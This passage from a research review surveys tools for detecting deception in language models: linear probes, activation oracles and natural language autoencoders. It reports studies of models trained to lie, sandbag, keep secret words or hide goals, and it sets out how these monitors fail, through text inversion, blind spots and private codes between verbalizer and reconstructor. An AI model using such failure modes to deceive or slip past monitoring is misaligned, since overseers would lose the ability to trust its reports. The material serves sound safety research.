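An invented example with two components shows why this can help. The first component records whether a reply opens with "No", and the second records whether it avoids giving details. In training, lies are at $(2, 1)$ and honest replies at $(-2, -1)$, so a probe with weights $(2, 1)$ separates them. In a new setting, lies happen to open with "Yes" and are at $(-2, 1)$, while honest replies are at $(2, -1)$. The probe now gives lies a score of −3 and honest replies a score of 3, so it classifies both wrongly. A probe that used only the second component would still classify both correctly.

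Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They kept 231 examples after dropping ambiguous cases. They tried several ways of choosing among the first 100 principal components. In the table, "Report" is the insider-trading test described above, and "Confirm" is a follow-up in which the model has already hidden its tip and the manager asks again.

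| Test set | All of the activation | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Insider trading, Confirm | 0.874 | Little room to improve | Little room to improve |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is a ceiling because it relies on labelled examples from the test set. A search added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the result on those examples, and stopped after about 8 to 15 components. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data, so that data did contain a direction that works on the other tests. However, finding it this way required labels that a developer wouldn't have.

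The middle column needs no such labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got more than 6, and the 19 that got a 6 in both of two runs formed the set. On the Report test this closed 78% of the gap to the ceiling:

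$$\frac{0.881 - 0.706}{0.929 - 0.706} \approx 0.78$$

On Sandbagging the same calculation gives 25%. Yoo and Skapars think this is because sandbagging is the least like role-playing.

The descriptions make the difference plausible. Two of the original probe's most heavily weighted components mainly contrast denials with admissions, and the judge thought they depended on explicit words like "No". One component that helped on both Report and Sandbagging contrasts deflecting a question with giving details. But another that helped on both seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates, and the judge gave it a 3. Either the search picked it partly by luck or the description missed what it encodes. Yoo and Skapars didn't intervene on any component to find out, and they used one model and one training set.

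A related remedy derives probe directions from personas. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), researchers had models play honest and deceptive personas, and found that probes restricted to the main directions separating those personas transferred better than ordinary probes. Al Zami and colleagues derived a direction from a wider set of personas and tested it on Liars' Bench. For three of four models, it ranked lies above honest responses more reliably than probes trained on a single dataset did.

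They then looked at replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, and the persona directions separated the two groups no better than random directions did. On such lies, the directions had mostly been tracking the wording of a denial. A direction built from the model's knowledge did better on some models. The team tested six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest replies, and each caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

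### When the label is in doubt

All these scores assume that the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is often doubtful for deception. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers can observe that a statement is false, but a model can produce a false statement for other reasons.

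A model that says something false may be mistaken, or it may have learned a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice, for example, probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The paper compares this to an opossum playing dead, rather than a poker player who bluffs because of what the other players will think. To tell a reflex from deliberate deception, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener believes.

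Role-play is the most common problem, because researchers often get models to lie by giving them a part to play. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him there had been no breach, but its reply described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would count this as dishonest. When asked who had probably written prompts like these, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader, so it is unclear whether Gemini was deceiving anyone.

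Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often determine what a model believes in one conversation, then count it as lying if it contradicts that belief in another. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The authors conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

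In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user says that a correct answer would help build a weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. This looks more like an awkward refusal than an attempt to deceive.

Because of these problems, a probe that fails to transfer may be missing real deception, or the labels may be counting role-play as deception. Suppose 100 replies are labelled "deceptive" and 100 "honest", but in 40 of the "deceptive" replies the model was only playing a role. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag the other 60 and give everything else the same low score, for a recall of 60% and an AUROC of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If all 100 were real lies, a flawed detector that missed 40 of them would get the same numbers. Success is ambiguous too, since a detector of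 role-play would score perfectly on a dataset where every lie was part of a role.

The probe was wrong to flag the Boeing answer as a lie, because the answer was true. The near-perfect scores of probes trained on each dataset are harder to interpret. They show that the two groups of replies differ inside the model, but that difference could come from how the researchers staged the scenarios rather than from deception.

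Cooney and colleagues tried to ensure that replies labelled as lies contradicted what the model believed. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits, and kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 on models instructed to lie. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the loss in accuracy came from a poorly placed threshold.

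The team also gave untrained models one of the hidden behaviours through a system prompt. The Apollo-style probe did poorly on these too. Since training wasn't involved, this was probably because this style of lying was too unlike the probe's examples. A second probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie?", did well on the prompted models and did worse only on the trained ones.

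However, checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so this approach can only produce test lies that some method already detects. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the team had used that reasoning to select the examples.

### What a fallible probe is good for

One reply is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Liars' Bench does this by defining a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce, and a strategic deceiver would normally have to make some. But the definition still depends on belief, so role-play and prompts that change beliefs remain a problem.

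Probes trained on simple lies may turn out to work on serious ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't deny this, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and that developers will need evidence before they take a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, because of a probe. They see more promise in studying models that act as well as talk, since a model's actions can contradict its statements.

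There is also some evidence that deception is easier to detect in more capable models. A probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored at most 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on Llama-3.3-70B. The paper suggests model size as a reason. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, though only for lies the models were instructed to tell.

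Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it, instead of trying to build a universal detector. When they generated test data for each of their 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 types but ranked among the top three on only 8. Their plan is reasonable for a known threat, but it offers no protection against a kind of deception nobody thought to list.

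Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach for lie detectors to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They distinguish this from the weaker hope that a detector adds something to an audit alongside other tools, even if it only picks up misbehaviour in general. Doubts about labels matter less for this purpose, because an investigator can look into a flagged reply without first settling what the model believed. A probe also adds little computation beyond a dot product, since it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. For these reasons, the DeepMind team expects probes to be useful for monitoring. But while a probe with a recall of 73% at best can justify a closer look at the replies it flags, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is honest.

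## Activation oracles: models trained to answer questions about activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained to answer. In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed a more flexible tool, a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. They named the task LatentQA. Early versions covered only narrow topics, such as what a model had inferred about its user. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on a much wider mix of tasks, hoping the models could then answer questions unlike any in their training.

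An auditor could ask an oracle what a model is hiding without first collecting examples of hidden things. But trust in the oracle's answers has to be based on its accuracy on questions that researchers can check.

### How an oracle is built

An oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model whose activations it will answer questions about. Researchers add a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) to the copy and train only those. To ask a question, they run the target on some text and save its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt that names the layer, contains one placeholder for each saved activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

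While the oracle processes this prompt, the researchers add the saved activations to its residual stream at the placeholders, just after the second layer. With $h_i$ for the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ for the saved one, the new activation is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The second term rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$. If $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i = (0, 200)$, the second term is $(0, 5)$ and the sum is $(3, 9)$. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its length. It also never receives the target's text.

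The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about system prompts.** The target has instructions to behave in some way, for instance to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behavior.
- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the saved activations. This makes up about 60% of the examples, because it needs no labels and works on any text.

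Training is cheap. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it took 10 GPU hours.

### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained earlier in 2025 to keep secrets. Twenty of these were copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues ran the copies on prompts that tried to extract the word, saved the activations, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, it scored 59%, against 52% for earlier interpretability methods, but clever prompting of the target model scored higher.

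The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so its training data included none from models with a secret. It also worked on differences between activations, which were not in its training data either. The team fine-tuned models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and gave the oracle only the difference. From its answers, an auditing agent could typically name the topic of the bad advice, such as risky finance. An older method did equally well but needed tuning for each task.

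In a third test, the team fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, ran them on only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for the person's favorite food or sport. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% for three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models got over 80% right, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. But their knowledge was brittle, since they fell to near chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer, and the activations may never have held the facts very clearly.

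Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and that its training doesn't teach it to express doubt. They also note that the secret-keeping models are simpler than real ones, because fine-tuning changed them in only one or two respects.

### Right answers that need no reading

A correct answer from an oracle doesn't show that it extracted anything from the activation beyond the nearby text. One reason is text inversion, in which the oracle may recover the words near the activation and answer from those. Most of its training examples ask for such words, so it is well trained to do this. For example, if the target model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic, an auditor could have learned as much by reading the transcript.

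The other confound is the oracle's own knowledge. An oracle is a capable language model with most of the target's knowledge, so it may answer a factual question correctly whatever activation it receives. Anthropic raises a subtler version of this problem in its summary of the work. A target may represent several details about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. The oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the target's.

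Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much these confounds matter. Privileged information here means information that someone can get from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The researchers started with a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. The target processes a text about, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations. They averaged the scores over six kinds of fact.

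| Model | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model tied with the trained verbalizer on Llama and beat it on Ministral. The verbalizer may still have read the activations, but the benchmark can't show this because a model can pass it without them.

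The team then tested whether text inversion could realistically produce these scores. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave its imperfect reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama. This method averaged 0.64, while the verbalizer averaged 0.61 on activations from the same layer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its decoder is trained only to reconstruct the source text, without question-answering data. After further tuning on preferred outputs, it scored about 0.61 on questions about the activations, compared with 0.52 for LatentQA.

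To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues taught only the target a set of facts about invented people, whom Karvonen and colleagues later borrowed. They made three versions of the facts. In the first, each person's tastes fit the stereotype that goes with the name. In the second, they shuffled the tastes among the people. In the third, the people and their tastes are all made up, including the names of the foods.

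With stereotyped facts, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. With shuffled facts, its accuracy was 3% for country and at most 8% for any other attribute, and its answers fit the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In the made-up world it scored zero on everything, though this test may be a little too hard, since the verbalizer would have had to spell words it had never seen.

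In the more damaging reverse experiment, the verbalizer learned the made-up world and the target didn't, so the target's activations held no information about that world. The verbalizer still gave the answer that was correct in the made-up world 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But none of them came from the target's knowledge, and an auditor would have credited the target with facts it had never encountered.

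These verbalizers were trained only on questions about system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled facts, and with a broader training mix they recovered some of them. The 14% and 35% are evidence that the oracle reads the activations, because neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge contained the answer. The secret words are evidence of the same kind, but success on ordinary factual questions is not.

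### Safety-relevant questions

Models with planted secrets may also be unusually easy for oracles to interpret. Fine-tuning on narrow data can add nearly the same vector to every activation, and oracles are very good at detecting added vectors. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) therefore tested the released oracles on models without planted secrets, mostly Qwen3-32B working on reasoning problems.

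Over 77 queries on 33 pieces of reasoning, a judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When the reasoning was about counting arrangements of plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens.

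The team then designed three tasks where recovering nearby text wouldn't help. In the first, the target was about to answer an arithmetic problem without any written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number. For problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, it predicted "the number 10". When the team asked a second way, it mostly predicted 12. The team didn't check whether the true number ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers.

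The second task was sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. The team chose dilemmas on which Qwen reliably switched sides when the user hinted at a preference, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Given Qwen's whole reply, the oracle distinguished sycophantic replies from the others with an AUC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the team tested it on the data it was trained on, which inflates its score. The oracle's test set had only 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. If each prompt produced one reply, the standard error of the oracle's AUC is about 0.13, so the oracle could be fairly good or no better than chance.

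For the third test, the team wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and the other missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They picked 54 neutral phrases from Qwen's reasoning, like "That means we only need to", that don't reveal which version it was solving. They also reran the incomplete puzzles with the exact phrase from the complete version spliced in. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

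| Puzzle | Phrase at the tested point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

In the first and third rows, the text is identical and only the target's internal state differs. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. Its answers changed when the text changed but almost never when only the internal state did, as text inversion predicts. The test assumes that the missing fact leaves a trace in the activations at those few tokens. If it doesn't, even a perfect oracle would have failed.

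Results were more mixed when the oracle had to explain why a model was about to stop and change course. It was correct and specific in about 10% of 2,300 cases, or 5% after the team removed cases that another model could solve from the preceding text. The team then edited the earlier text in 15 cases to give the model a different reason for changing course, keeping the tested tokens the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of these, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the tested tokens.

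Closer to its training, the oracle did show some signal:

- Choosing among four possible reasons for a change of course, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the text of the tested tokens. There were just 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.
- It predicted the tokens before an activation with an F1 score of 0.45 and those after it with 0.38. A model with only the text scored 0.20 and 0.30.
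- When the team steered a model very gently toward talking like a pirate, the oracle noticed before anything showed in the output.

Jakkli and colleagues also asked about topics that Chinese models censor, where the second confound dominated. The oracle revealed the censored facts at least as readily without activations as with them, because it already knew them and its fine-tuning had loosened the censorship. In a workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they recommend running every oracle without activations as a standard check. They say the overall result meaningfully lowered their opinion of current oracles, but that they may have used the oracles wrongly and that the problems seem fixable.

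### A better-trained oracle

Some fixes came within months. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the vagueness to the system-prompt data. Many of its questions ask for details that the activations probably don't hold, which trains an oracle to make up answers. They replaced this data with questions written by a language model, which split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The oracle gets activations from the first part, and the question is meant to be hard to answer from that part's text. They also trained context prediction on the target's own output (on-policy data) instead of web text, supplied activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly.

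To measure progress, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tasks that includes sycophancy, secret words, and a version of the test with identical text and different internal states. On a scale where 0 is chance, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and on-policy data alone to 0.274. Specificity improved from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucination at first got worse, because specific claims are easier to get wrong, and then improved with each later change. The researchers describe the capability gains as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. Oracles trained on particular tasks could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it.

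They also think that Jakkli and colleagues underrated the original oracle. It tends to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, which lowers its accuracy even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability in the right cases. On their own sycophancy task, its accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the earlier score of 0.60, which was already an AUC, but it could explain part of it if that score came from the oracle's plain answers instead of its probabilities. The oracle can also do worse when it is given too few activations. When explaining changes of course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty, which was better than asking Qwen3-8B to explain them from the full text.

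An oracle's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. As a control, it also asked the oracle about activations from a point where the model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. So if an oracle finds nothing, the problem may be the question, and an auditor would need a control like this for every wording.

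### When to believe an answer

Since oracles often guess, an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. Bauer and colleagues suggest randomly sampling several answers to the same question and keeping an answer only if most samples agree on it. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

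Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied this more thoroughly in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*. A confidence score is calibrated if, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The team compared five kinds of score on four oracles, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each pairing of score and oracle. They took activations only from the prompt, such as "Hint me", so the oracle couldn't solve the riddle using hints from the target's reply. The AUROC columns show how well each score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

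| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 samples | AUROC, choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 is useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 answered "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement predicts accuracy much better. At the default amount of randomness, it differed from the true accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, and Torrielli and colleagues could tune the randomness with only five labeled secret words.

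The best method scores each of the 20 possible words directly and picks the most likely one. It raised accuracy on every oracle and more than doubled it on two. When the oracles answered freely, most of their wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word. An oracle can therefore extract more from an activation than its written answer suggests. But this method needs a list of possible answers, and someone looking for an unknown objective doesn't have one. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement in that case to decide which answers to check by hand first.

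Agreement between samples also doesn't reveal errors that the oracle makes consistently. If the oracle outputs "10" for every arithmetic problem, it may well output "10" in all twenty samples.

### Blind spots for a particular word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse. Such training is an obvious way to try to improve an oracle, and Bauer and colleagues list training on fine-tuned models among the directions they are excited about. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained an oracle on each copy using Karvonen and colleagues' recipe.

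On the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret. This weakness was specific to the word. When a copy had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a copy whose secret was "leaf" was bad at reporting "leaf" and much better at reporting "moon", and vice versa. On copies that refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

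The information did reach the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own late layers could still identify the secret word, and the word became easier to recover when the researchers removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. They haven't found the exact mechanism. One plausible reason is that the word leaves a trace in nearly all of the copy's activations but the training questions are never about it, so the oracle learns to ignore it as background.

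This result comes from one 8B model and five words. But the blind spot is awkward for auditors, because it forms around information that is always present in the suspect model's activations and never appears in its output. Bersia and Gaintseva avoid it by training the oracle on a version of the model from before it had a secret. An auditor may not have access to that version.

### Oracles compared with reading the transcript

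Newer oracles are better at detecting lies, but like deception probes, they can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that deny having a hidden goal. The oracle's AUROC for distinguishing these lies from honest answers ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, it caught 13 to 99% of the lies from seven of the models, but only 6% (18 of 282) from the eighth.

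*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares oracles with simpler ways of monitoring a model. On five tests with Qwen3.6-27B, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, a recent oracle from the research lab Transluce had an average AUROC of 0.796. A more capable model that only read the transcript scored 0.828. The paper's own method scored 0.907. It trains the model itself to answer questions about its behavior in a separate role, which has access to both the transcript and the model's internal computation. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without access to Qwen's internals, scored below 0.7, so that access probably helps. All these results are for one model, and the cheating test had only 40 cases.

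An oracle that does worse on average than a transcript reader might still catch things the transcript doesn't show. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. But in a footnote, they describe an early experiment in which a model trained on the same questions, but given the target's text instead of its activations, did about as well as the oracle. They aren't confident enough in this result to rely on it. If it is correct, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but they would be no better than a text-based monitor at catching misbehavior.

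## Natural language autoencoders: explanations scored by reconstruction

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't require known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. The closer the estimate is to the original, the better the score.

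The verbalizer describes an activation without being asked a question, so it can bring up things an auditor wouldn't have thought to ask about. But the score only measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, so an explanation can score well and still contain false statements.

### How the method works

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace one token's embedding in the prompt (the list of numbers a token has when it enters the network) with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description, and a learned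 linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

A plain copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it was never trained on such input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what came before each cut, prompting it to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude's summaries are guesses based on the text, because it never saw the activations. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

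Reinforcement learning then improves the score without any more summaries. Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for $h$, and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. The loss is the average squared error, and the FVE rises as it falls:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

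The method requires a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Explaining each activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Why a high score does not require true sentences

The description affects the loss only through $R(z)$. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Russian" for French text and "French" for Russian text. The reconstructor can learn to swap the words back, and the FVE is then the same as with true descriptions.

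Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabeling of texts. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V) = R\circ V$$

A score that depends only on the round trip cannot distinguish the two pairs, however high it is. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not that training produces them.

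The loss doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their finished verbalizers for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. These tests wouldn't reveal a swap like the one above, though, because a paraphrase of a false sentence makes the same false claim.

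A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can reveal such a swap. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used small models and template texts whose exact content was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With an independent reconstructor, most of that dependence disappeared, while true claims kept their effect on the reconstruction.

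The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show less sign of private codes. Denamganaï had reconstructors judge which of several accounts of a conversation best fitted a description. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. It had an advantage on descriptions of Gemma's activations, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

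### How often the claims are true

Verbalizers make up details even without a code. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the opening of a couplet about a carrot, one description of its activations quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common such confabulations are by running the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. Claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or another entity and 24% for claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least close to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage did not mention.

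Repetition helps to separate true claims from false ones. The team ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true. They also tested whether the reconstructor could check single claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The data are noisy, so the team calls the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

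Dingeto found reconstruction an even weaker test of specific facts. He took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions written by the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer and changed each one to a false alternative. This made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a related test often missed a topic that he knew was in the activation. Still, the reconstruction stayed accurate when he paraphrased the descriptions and became much worse when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

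All of these figures are for claims about the input text, which researchers can check directly. The verbalizer may confabulate more about the model's thinking than about the text, or less, and we can't tell which from the 64% figure. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, acknowledges that errors about internal reasoning are harder to catch. It advises reading descriptions for their themes and looking for independent confirmation.

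Smaller models have much higher confabulation rates. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. The text did not support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93% of the verbalizers' claims. This measure is stricter than counting only false claims, because it also includes claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

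The same descriptions were still informative. A judge given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Findings also differ on how training affects confabulation. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose along with the FVE. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. All three are wrong, but the last two sound a bit like the real name, which may be enough to help a reconstructor.

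### A verbalizer that starts from false statements

Claude's guesses set the verbalizer's starting point. To test how much of them remains after training, Zhang and Turner changed the guesses and trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026.

The first experiments used additions that had nothing to do with the text. Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

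The result was very different when they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude mostly complied. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained one NLA on these summaries and another on normal ones, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the resulting claims against the text.

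| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although over 99% of the claims from one of them were implausible. Training also cut the normally initialized verbalizer's plausible claims by almost two thirds. So reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't vary with the activation, but keeps false statements that do.

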